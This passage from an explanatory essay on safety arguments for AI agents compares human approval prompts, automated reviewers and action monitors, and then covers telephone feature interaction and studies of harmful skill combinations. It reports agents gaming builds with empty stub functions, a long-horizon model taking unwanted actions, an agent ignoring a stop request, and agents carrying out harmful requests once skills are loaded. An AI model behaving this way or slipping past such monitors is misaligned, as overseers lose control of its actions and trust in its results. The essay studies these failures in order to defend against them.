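| Approving each action | Every action | Must judge each command alone | Seconds, perhaps hundreds of times a day | Before it runs | If the agent's explanation doesn't sway them |
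| Approving a class | One example | Must foresee all that the rule permits | Yes, once | Only by withdrawing the rule | One mistake covers every later action |
| Reviewing finished work | The result, not the steps | Must grasp the whole change | Needs more as output grows | Can reject the code, not undo earlier actions | If they read the code themselves |
| Approval by a model | Only what the model refers to them | Must see why it was referred | More for each case | Only if the model refers it in time | Now also a question about the second model |

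The last premise is easiest to see as a product:

P(harm) = P(agent attempts it) × P(person approves it, given that the agent attempts it)

The second factor concerns only dangerous actions. A person who rejects many clumsy requests may still approve nearly every dangerous one, if those seem reasonable to them for the same reasons that led the agent to propose them.

### How often users approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, though its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93 percent. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone doesn't establish this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports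 that Codex's automatic reviewer, which is not subject to boredom, approved 99.1 percent of the requests it received inside OpenAI.

Claude Code's users do reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently read those. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

Experienced Claude Code users manually approve fewer actions and interrupt the agent more often, Anthropic found in a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rises with experience. Interruptions rise from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent.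 Anthropic attributes the shift to growing trust, but notes that Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless users changed the setting, so some users may only have changed it to suit their existing preferences. The interruptions suggest that experienced users still pay attention, but the rate doesn't distinguish between stopping dangerous actions and stopping merely unhelpful ones.

Many users also write rules that make most prompts unnecessary. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent have rules nearly as broad, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. The assumption that the user approves each command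 was therefore false for those sessions, even though it correctly described the default and the developer had changed nothing.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

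Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks together would have reduced auto mode's misses only from 116 to 110. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but would have caught about 16 (13.6 percent) if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore overstate the protection, though only slightly in this case.

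Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Two effects known to psychologists could have contributed to these results: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and vigilance decrement, the loss of attention during long monitoring. Part of the fall in refusals may reflect differences between people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and faster clickers get through more prompts.

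The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and a programmer whose own files were at stake might do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, human approval would have to be several times better than this before anyone could rely on it as a strong safeguard in a safety argument.

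### Reviewing finished code

Checking the finished work avoids the stream of small prompts, but the reviewer then has to keep up with everything the agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

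| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers have a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approve the remaining pull requests. The change affected everyone's code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review.

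Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and pull request authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost human comments had caught few problems, perhaps the AI reviewers caught the same ones, or perhaps nobody has found the new defects yet. He and colleagues claim only evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. This limitation matters a good deal for a safety argument, because a security hole can remain in merged code for months without anyone reversing the change.

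Other studies find a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46 percent for other code. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests co-written by a human and an AI received no explicit review before contributors closed them.

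*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) seems to show the opposite, since pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments than those from humans. But it counts comments per pull request, and a large change can attract more comments in total while getting less attention per line. The AI-written changes at He's company were larger than the others.

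### Half a million lines in 11 days

The time premise fails most clearly when many agents work at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. It was written by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and the new version was ready to merge after 11 days, a rate of about 48,700 lines of the original a day.

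Suppose an engineer can read 500 lines an hour closely enough to notice mistakes. This speed is an assumption, not a measurement. The reading time is then

535,496 ÷ 500 ≈ 1,071 hours

or 134 working days of eight hours. Each day's output would take about 97 hours to read. At ten times the speed it would still take nearly ten hours a day, every day, with no time left for supervising the agents. The pull request in fact added over a million lines, so the true burden was about twice as large.

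Sumner read a lot of the code side by side with the original, though he doesn't claim to have read it all, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. Two separate copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. Bun's existing tests, with more than a million individual checks, all had to pass, and he confirmed that none had been skipped. When he saw the same fault repeatedly, such as agents replacing functions with empty stand-ins to get code to compile, he changed the instructions that produced it.

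The translation introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a Zig check also updated a list of files. Rust removes such checks from the released version, so the update stopped happening there, though it still worked in the developers' debug version. A reviewer comparing the two texts line by line could easily miss this, and so could a second reviewer using the same method. Running the released version is a more independent test than another reading.

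A translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program defines the correct behaviour. If an agent wrote the shop a new refund system, the shop couldn't rely on the same evidence, because there wouldn't be a million existing checks to run.

### Approval by a second model

Auto mode allows read-only actions and edits inside the project, since those edits can be reviewed later through version control. A classifier model decides whether to allow any other action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence the decision. A quick first pass wrongly flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a slower second pass then reasons about the flagged ones. According to Anthropic, the second pass reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from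 6.6 to 17 percent.

Codex confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and sends requests to act outside it to a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The limits on what the agent can do without asking stay the same, so a re-assessment can keep its premises about the sandbox and needs new evidence only for those about the reviewer.

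Most of the reported miss rates come from the developers themselves. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied the attacks in one test.

| Check | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Claude Code | Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
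| Codex | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The figure based on real actions is the most relevant to ordinary use, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In an outside test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode did much worse, missing 81 percent of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. This is a secondhand account of an early version, and ambiguous cases are harder than typical ones, so the figure isn't an estimate for everyday work. It does suggest that the rate depends heavily on which cases the tester chooses.

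In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. An attentive user would have had an advantage here, because they would know what they meant.

Two further results look stronger than they are. In a commissioned test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded with the permission checks off, so the models themselves account for nearly all of the resistance. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and both percentages depend on what else the systems flagged.

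### Fewer and better-chosen questions

Constant permission prompts can make a system less safe. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. They illustrate the alternative, automatic review, with 10,000 actions in Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, and manual approval would interrupt the user for the other 720. The automatic reviewer approves 713 of those and denies seven. In four of the seven denied cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, so the user hears about only three.

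A person can think properly about three requests, but not about 720. But this arrangement is safer only if the reviewer picks the right three and the user examines them with care. Neither company reports how well users judge the requests that still reach them. After hundreds of actions have gone well, automation bias might lead users to approve those requests too.

The amount of work also matters. If an agent takes n actions, a fraction d of them are dangerous and the check misses a fraction m, the expected number of dangerous actions that get through is

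n × d × m

In the tester study, m was 0.864 for people and 0.110 for auto mode. With the same d, an agent in auto mode could take almost eight times as many actions before more harm got through than under human review. For a careful reviewer who misses only 5 percent, switching to auto mode would more than double the harm even if the agent did no extra work. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

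### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Permission prompts and automatic approval both usually deal with one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods, after the model took unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had not captured. Some steps looked acceptable individually, but nobody would have approved what they achieved together, so a person who understood each step could still have missed the problem.

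Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

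Replaying real incidents is a good test because it shows whether the new safeguard would have worked where the old one failed. It doesn't test how the monitor handles failures nobody has seen yet. The model also doesn't always repeat its earlier behavior in a replay, so a run without an incident may be due to chance rather than the safeguard. OpenAI doesn't report the monitor's catch rates.

### What has to replace a human check

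Before removing an approval step, a team should find out what the step catches. It can't learn this from approval rates, but it can from planted cases. Suppose the shop mixes 100 fictitious unjustified refund requests into an employee's ordinary work, blocks payment on them, and gives the same requests to the proposed automatic check. The employee catches 60 and the automatic check catches 85, but the automatic check misses 10 that the employee catches.

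The automatic check scores better, but the shop still has reason to look at those 10 requests. If they are all for expensive goods, switching to it could reduce the number of bad refunds but increase the money lost. The shop could keep the employee for refunds above a certain amount, since a person can realistically make a few careful decisions a day. The test should also include legitimate refunds, because a check that refuses everything would catch all 100.

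The table's questions about the person also have to be answered for the replacement. The shop needs to know whether it receives the information the employee used, such as the customer's order history, and whether it can act before the money leaves. If the same model writes the recommendation and approves it, the shop also needs evidence that the approver doesn't fail on the same requests as the assistant. That evidence has to come from testing the approver on bad recommendations the assistant actually produced, not on requests the shop made up.

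Some of the protection can come from limits that don't depend on anyone's judgement, such as the sandbox in Codex or a daily cap on refunds. The ability to stop the system also needs its own test, since an agent may continue after being told to stop, as Summer Yue's did in her inbox. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The shop could set a similar rule for refunds, but it would then need an employee who still knows how to assess them.

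## Telephone features that worked alone and failed together

So far the shop has made one change to its assistant at a time. If it adds several tools, each may pass its own tests, but they may still fail together. Telephone companies had this problem decades ago, when customers began to combine services such as call waiting and call forwarding.

### Additions to a basic call

Computer-controlled exchanges arrived in the 1960s and let telephone companies offer optional additions to the basic call. The AT&T researcher Pamela Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, calls such an addition a feature and defines it as "an increment of functionality", usually with a coherent purpose. A system then has the form

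B + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + …

where B is the basic service, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever rule combines them. Customers subscribe to the features they want and can switch many of them on and off.

A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes what another does. Telephone features are prone to this because they all modify the same service, a live conversation between people. *Feature interaction*, a survey of the research by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), gives the example of someone who is on the phone and has both call waiting and forwarding when busy. When another call comes in, call waiting should announce it and forwarding should send it elsewhere, but the exchange can't do both. Companies usually developed and tested each feature in isolation, so their tests could not reveal the conflict.

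Telecommunications engineers have recognised the problem since the early 1980s, according to *About Feature Interaction*, Zave's page on her research. It caused software bugs, late and expensive projects, and confused customers. The problem is difficult partly because a new feature can make true statements about the old system false. Once forwarding exists, for example, a call may not go to the number the caller dialled. Atlee (2015), in *Feature Modularity*, quotes Zave as saying that she could not think of one interesting assertion that would hold for a public telephone network with all its features. This is a problem for anyone writing a safety argument, because its premises are assertions of that kind.

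### Blocked callers, anonymous mail and busy lines

In one of Zave's examples, Carol has blocked all calls from Alice, and Bob is forwarding his calls to Carol. Alice dials Bob. The forwarding feature sends the call on to Carol and replaces Alice's address with Bob's, on the grounds that Bob is responsible for this part of the call:

(from Alice, to Bob) → (from Bob, to Carol)

Carol's blocking feature checks the caller's address, finds Bob's, and lets the phone ring. Both features worked as their designers intended, but blocking depends on the caller's address identifying the person calling, and forwarding changed that address. The new address also breaks a feature for returning missed calls. If Carol tries to return the call, she rings Bob's number, which forwards the call back to her.

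In another example, Bob wants to email Alice anonymously, so he uses a remailer, a service that gives him an alias and forwards Alice's messages to his real address. He then goes on holiday and switches on an automatic reply. When Alice next writes to the alias, the remailer forwards her message, and the automatic reply goes straight to her from Bob's real address. The remailer could hide Bob's identity only in messages that passed through it. The shop's output filter has the same weakness, so an email connector can bypass it.

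The features in Zave's third example work well together only because a rule chooses between them. Several features may be able to handle a busy line, and each has an action, a condition and a priority. The exchange carries out only the highest-priority action whose condition is met. Suppose voicemail applies whenever the line is busy, and forwarding to a colleague applies when the line is busy during office hours. If forwarding has the higher priority, a caller at 11 in the morning reaches the colleague and a caller at 8 in the evening reaches voicemail.

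Without the priority rule, whoever added forwarding would also have to rewrite voicemail's condition as

E₁ and not E₂

A third feature with an even higher priority would require exceptions in both of the existing ones. With n such features, programmers would have to write n(n − 1)/2 exceptions, or 45 for ten features. They might also have to edit another company's software. With the rule, they can add a feature without changing the others.

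### Interactions that people want

In the busy-line example, voicemail doesn't do what its description says, and the customer wants it that way. Zave stresses that many interactions are useful, although most of the literature treats them all as faults. She describes a doctor who calls patients from home using a feature that shows them his practice's number. If a patient calls back later, another feature finds the doctor wherever he is. Together, the two features protect his privacy and make sure the patient can reach him.

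The same interaction can be right for one customer and wrong for another. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, who forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's phone. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, and Carol is his secretary, Alice's calls should ring in Bob's office, because she wouldn't receive them at Carol's desk. The forwarding settings are the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out what the customers want.

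Engineers therefore have to detect interactions, decide which ones are harmful, prevent those, and check that the useful ones work.

### How the combinations multiply

The number of pairs among n features is n(n − 1)/2, and the number of triples is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6.

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

At half an hour per combination, a tester would need about 610 hours to test every pair among 50 features and 9,800 hours, or nearly five working years, to test every triple. According to Atlee, some telephone systems have more than 1,000 features.

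Even these figures leave out cases where a feature interacts with another copy of itself. Zave describes a feature that waits until two phones are both free and then calls them. If Alice and Bob each use it to reach the other, both copies may start at about the same moment, find a phone busy, wait the same length of time and fail again. This can continue indefinitely, even though both phones are free between attempts.

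Calder and colleagues found that many researchers favoured filtering because most combinations of features are harmless. A quick check removes the combinations that are unlikely to cause problems, and experts examine the rest. This saves a great deal of work, but the experts never see an interaction that the filter wrongly removes.

### Detection at design time

Much of the research tried to find interactions before anyone had built the features. An engineer writes a formal model of each feature and a property that it should have. If feature F₁ satisfies property φ₁ and F₂ satisfies φ₂, a program checks whether

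F₁ ⊕ F₂ satisfies φ₁ and φ₂

where ⊕ means that the features run together. For forwarding, the property might be that an unanswered call goes to another number, and for voicemail that the system records a message. Each is true of its own feature, but they can't both be true of the same call, so the check fails.

In *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, Braithwaite and Atlee (1994) proposed describing each feature in a table. Each row lists the feature's current state, an incoming signal, the signals it sends out, its next state and any assertion it makes, such as a claim on shared equipment. Their algorithms compare these tables to find four kinds of interaction, one of which occurs when two features need the same equipment. They wanted to automate the comparison because there were too many combinations for people to check and outside developers were unlikely to know the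 existing features well.

The main technical obstacle is the number of states. Ten features with eight states each can combine into up to 8¹⁰ states, or about a billion. Calder and colleagues found that only a few methods could check everything and that many examined selected behavior instead. A check also applies only to the model, which may differ from the software the company installs. Most researchers had tested their methods on interactions they already knew about, which is weak evidence that the methods would find new ones.

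Even so, writing the models was useful because it made engineers state their unspoken assumptions. An engineer writing down how call blocking identifies a caller might well have noticed that forwarding changes the address.

### Feature managers and negotiation

Other researchers accepted that some interactions would escape detection and tried to handle them during the call. Many used a feature manager, a program that monitors network signals and controls which features may act.

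Some managers used a table of which features could run together, which worked only if somebody had already analysed every pair. For others, engineers first ran each feature alone in an isolated environment and recorded its behavior, and the manager later compared these records on the live network. This method could handle old, poorly documented software, but the network had to store a record for every feature. A third design needed no advance information. It assumed a conflict whenever two features tried to handle the same event, tried out the possible responses, and chose one by a simple order of precedence. It was easy to extend to new features, but the manager had too little information about them to determine what the customer would prefer.

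With negotiation, the features exchange proposals until they find an outcome acceptable to all of them. In one version, each feature scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100 and the system carries out the highest-scoring one. Someone still has to define in advance when two goals conflict, and the features need a way to communicate, which the telephone networks of the time barely provided. The Canadian company Mitel used a form of negotiation in a product, but Calder and colleagues found no conclusive study of industrial use.

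Many run-time methods resolved a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues defend this as reasonable, because a call is cheap and the worst result is an annoyed customer. The same approach wouldn't suit systems that can't safely be switched off during use, such as a car's brakes. Atlee describes an interaction between the regenerative and anti-lock brakes of the 2010 Toyota Prius that lengthened its stopping distance, with 62 reported crashes and 12 injuries.

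### A fixed order for the features

In 1996, Zave and the software engineer Michael Jackson devised Distributed Feature Composition, which turns the plus sign in Zave's formula into a fixed rule for combining features. It arranges the features in a chain, and a call's signals pass through one feature at a time. Each feature can act on a signal, change it or pass it on, without any information about which other features are in the chain. Two features never react to the same signal at once, and a feature's place in the chain determines its priority.

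This architecture has the best record in practice of the methods described here. *Distributed Feature Composition*, the project's own page, reports that the team delivered eleven advanced features in two months for a trial of AT&T's CallVantage, an internet telephone service that later had 100,000 customers. AT&T also used the architecture for internal teleconferences, which totaled millions of user-minutes each working day. Calder and colleagues concluded that the problem remained unsolved, but they published their survey before these deployments. The evidence comes from the people who built the system, however, and AT&T could require every feature in its service to follow the architecture.

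Somebody also has to choose the order of the features. *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014) describes a catalogue of rules that put one feature before another or forbid a combination. Customers can add their own ordering preferences. If the rules and preferences together require A before B, B before C and C before A, no order can satisfy them all, and the customer has to give something up.

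A fixed order also doesn't solve the problem of Carol's blocked caller. The call has to reach Bob before it can reach Carol, so forwarding always acts before her blocking feature. Zave later proposed conventions that all suppliers would have to follow for features that change addresses.

### Suppliers who keep their designs private

Most of these methods assume that someone can inspect every feature, or at least set rules for all of them. This became less realistic when governments opened telephone networks to competition. Calder and colleagues expected companies to keep the details of their services secret and to release new ones so often that nobody would have a complete list. A company could still check its own products against each other before release. For products from different companies, Calder and colleagues thought only run-time methods that needed no detailed knowledge would work,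 and these were the least developed.

Publishing the interfaces doesn't solve this. An interface might specify that a forwarding feature receives a call with two addresses and returns a call with two addresses. That describes both the version that keeps Alice's address and the version that replaces it. Carol's supplier would need to know what the returned address means, and Calder and colleagues say that specifying meaning is complex and difficult. They also say that social, commercial and possibly legal forces will largely determine who should be responsible when services from several companies clash.

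### What carries over to AI tools

An AI agent with several tools resembles a telephone network. Different suppliers write the tools, and users add them one by one to a working system. The tools also share resources such as a mailbox, a customer database or payment software.

AI tools also share the prompt. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes how an application that uses MCP sends the model the user's request together with the definitions of the available tools. An AI tool can therefore have an effect even when the model doesn't use it, whereas Carol's call-blocking feature affects a call only when it is switched on. In the experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues, merely being able to see the tools led models to refuse fewer harmful tasks.

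The biggest difference is in the rule for combining the parts, because nothing fixes the order in which an agent calls its tools. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a tool's description specifies what the tool can do but not how to use it with others. The model therefore has to work that out during the run. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between ordinary software packages and agent skills. A program can usually check packages for conflicts against declared rules before anything runs, whereas a model usually chooses between skills from short descriptions.

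Whether a safeguard works can depend on the order of steps. Suppose the shop installs an add-on that blocks known fraudsters by email address, and another that passes on messages from an online marketplace under the marketplace's address. The block works if the model checks the sender's address before passing a message on, but if it checks afterwards, the fraudster gets through, as Alice did, because the message now carries the marketplace's address. Fifty tools can form 19,600 groups of three, and the model could call each group in six orders, which makes 117,600 sequences even if it never repeats a tool.

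The contrast with telephones is only partial, because telephone companies often had poor documentation too. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that software engineers have always worked with weak or missing specifications. But they consider machine learning harder, because often nobody can state what a correct output would be. They describe a system of three learned models that wrote captions for pictures. When researchers corrected the objects the first model had detected in a photograph of a teddy bear, the caption got worse and mentioned a person who wasn't there. A supplier who improves one AI component therefore can't assume that the system around it will improve.

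### Putting fixed rules around the model

Kästner and colleagues recommend isolating components from each other and choosing a safe default for unforeseen conflicts, both remedies from the work on feature interaction. For example, if several parts of a self-driving car propose different speeds, the car can take the lowest. The shop could have its payment software take the lower of two proposed refunds and hold the payment if any tool objects. This rule would apply whatever order the model chose. Some developers are also trying to restore fixed rules among the instructions themselves. *SkillFusion* (2026) merges skills before use and settles some of their conflicts by priority.

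Priority rules work best for settings that the system can change back. *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things* (Zave, Cheung and Yarosh, 2015) describes an electronic door lock with several features. The night feature, which has the lowest priority, keeps the door locked. A resident's manual request to unlock it has the highest priority but expires after a minute, and the door locks again. No feature needs information about the others because each new setting replaces the last. Zave and colleagues exclude devices whose commands start an action that takes time to complete. The method doesn't suit emails or refunds either. A later command can't recall a message that someone has read or money that has been paid, so the shop's rule has to take effect before the payment.

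Kästner and colleagues also suggest that each component should come with a test of what it must still do when other components are present. The supplier of the fraud block could provide a message from a blocked sender, and the shop could send it through the system after every new installation. With 50 tools, this means 50 tests each time, far fewer than the number of triples. The tests would miss any failure that no supplier had thought to test for.

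The shop would also need to repeat each test. A telephone exchange with a fixed order should give the same result each time under the same conditions, so one test call would reveal Carol's problem. But if the model produces the harmful order in only one run out of 20, ten runs have a 60 percent chance of missing it. The shop would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

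## Agent skills and tools that are harmless one at a time

The shop's fraud block and its marketplace add-on each worked alone but failed together, much as call blocking and forwarding did. AI researchers have recently measured how often this happens, mostly with agent skills. Skill stores and companies usually check skills one by one, which can miss two problems even when nobody wrote a skill to do harm. A harmless skill can make an agent more likely to act on a harmful request, and two harmless skills can together do something neither could do alone.

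### Harmless skills and harmful requests

A skill for publishing a promotional image might tell an agent to download the original, edit it, post the result and confirm that the post appeared. Someone could use the same steps to publish a faked photograph. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such skills lead agents to do more harm. They ran each request without skills and again with the three skills that best matched it, keeping the model, system prompt, tools, permissions and starting conditions the same.

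The requests came in pairs, one harmless and one harmful, from three benchmarks: online services (101 pairs), computer use (65 pairs) and a simulated household robot (150 pairs). A language model wrote the skills from successful runs on other harmless tasks. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the agent took any action that broke the benchmark's safety rules, even if it never finished the harmful task.

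Across five models, the skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. They raised the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by the same amount, from 43.1 to 53.4 percent. That share rose for every model on every benchmark, by between 1.2 and 21.0 points. Skills written by experts had a similar effect, raising it by 12.7 points. In one household test, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. With skills, it recognised the danger but still put the phone in the microwave and switched it on.

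Zhang and colleagues also compared the runs request by request. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while 11 of the 165 runs that were unsafe without skills became safe. If the skills had no effect, we would expect about as many changes in each direction. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent didn't complete the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed them. These counts seem to come from Qwen3-30B, the only model whose rates match them.

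### Random skills and neutral text

Adding skills makes the prompt longer, which might itself change an agent's behavior. The researchers therefore ran the harmful requests again with skills drawn at random from the same collection, and with unrelated text of the same length.

| Text added to the prompt | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Unrelated text | 39.1% |
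| Random skills | 43.4% |
| Matching skills | 53.4% |

Length clearly isn't the cause. But the average for random skills combines opposite results, because they raised the rate from 55.2 to 63.5 percent in the household tests and lowered it from 24.7 to 18.6 percent in the tests of online services. Perhaps a household robot has so few kinds of action that even a random skill, such as one for finding and slicing an object, often fits the request.

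The step-by-step instructions seem to matter most. Deleting them from the skills while keeping the descriptions lowered Qwen's rate of unsafe actions by 7.7 to 19.4 points, depending on the benchmark. Deleting the descriptions instead had mixed effects. The researchers measured only unsafe actions in this experiment, so we don't know how useful the shortened skills would be.

Improving the skills made the problem worse. The researchers revised each model's skill collection 100 times, keeping only the revisions that improved performance on harmless tasks. Success on those tasks rose by a further 9.6 points on average, and unsafe actions rose by 4.9 points. A supplier who tests updates only on ordinary tasks could therefore release a less safe version without noticing.

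### A check before each tool call

Zhang and colleagues then added a second model that reviewed every tool call before the call took effect. The reviewer received the user's request, the agent's recent steps and the proposed call, but not the text of the skills. If it blocked a call, the run ended. The table shows the results for Qwen.

| Benchmark | Measure | No skills | Skills | Skills and check |
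|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Harmless tasks completed | 62.2% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Household | Unsafe runs | 71.3% | 86.7% | 44.0% |
| Online services | Harmless tasks completed | 69.2% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Online services | Unsafe runs | 22.8% | 30.7% | 6.9% |
| Computer use | Harmless tasks completed | 50.8% | 60.0% | 52.3% |
| Computer use | Unsafe runs | 53.8% | 66.2% | 20.0% |

The check reduced unsafe runs by 23.8 to 46.2 points and lowered success on harmless tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points. With both the skills and the check, the agent was more useful and did less harm than at the start. It still acted unsafely on 44 percent of the harmful household requests, so the check is not enough on its own. The true effect may also be smaller, because a language model also judged many of the violations and may have missed the same ones as the check.

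The study's main limitation is its choice of models. Four have between 20 and 30 billion parameters, and the fifth is GPT-5.4-nano, a small commercial model. Leading models may react less, as Claude did in the memory experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The study also measured unsafe actions only on harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether skills cause more accidents on ordinary customer requests.

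If the shop added a skill for processing returns, it should repeat its refusal tests with the skill loaded and include harmful requests about returns. Testing only requests on other subjects would probably underestimate the effect, as testing with random skills did on average.

### Two skills together

Two skills can also cause harm because one supplies what the other lacks. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two components can reach a forbidden result together even when neither can reach it alone, but a formal proof can't show how often real skills do this.

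In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built three sets of tests in simulated environments. The first paired a skill that only finds things, such as a file or a device, with a skill that can change them. The user's instructions were neutral and didn't ask for harm. A trial counted as harmful if the second skill acted on the target the first had found. This happened in 33.6 percent of trials on average across nine models. The rates for the skills alone were 0 and 1.4 percent, but a skill that only finds things could never have met the definition of harm, so the comparison means little.

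In the second set, a security-review skill endorsed a harmful skill before the agent decided whether to install it. The endorsement raised the installation rate from 1.1 to 83.9 percent across five models. In the third set, the agent decided on risky requests after another skill had given advice that did not amount to authorisation. The table shows the five models tested in all three sets.

| Model | Harm from finding and changing | Harmful skill installed after endorsement | Risky requests approved, without and with advice |
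|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7%, 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0%, 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5%, 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0%, 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4%, 47.3% |

Opus 4.5 did best in the first test and shared last place in the second, so a good result on one kind of combination is weak evidence about another, even for the same model. The third test also reveals less about combinations than it appears to, because much of the increase in approvals occurred without a second skill. Across its ten models, approvals rose from 15.7 to 34.0 percent with the advice, but they also rose to 27.0 percent when the agent received related background information without a second skill.

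### How common harmful pairs are

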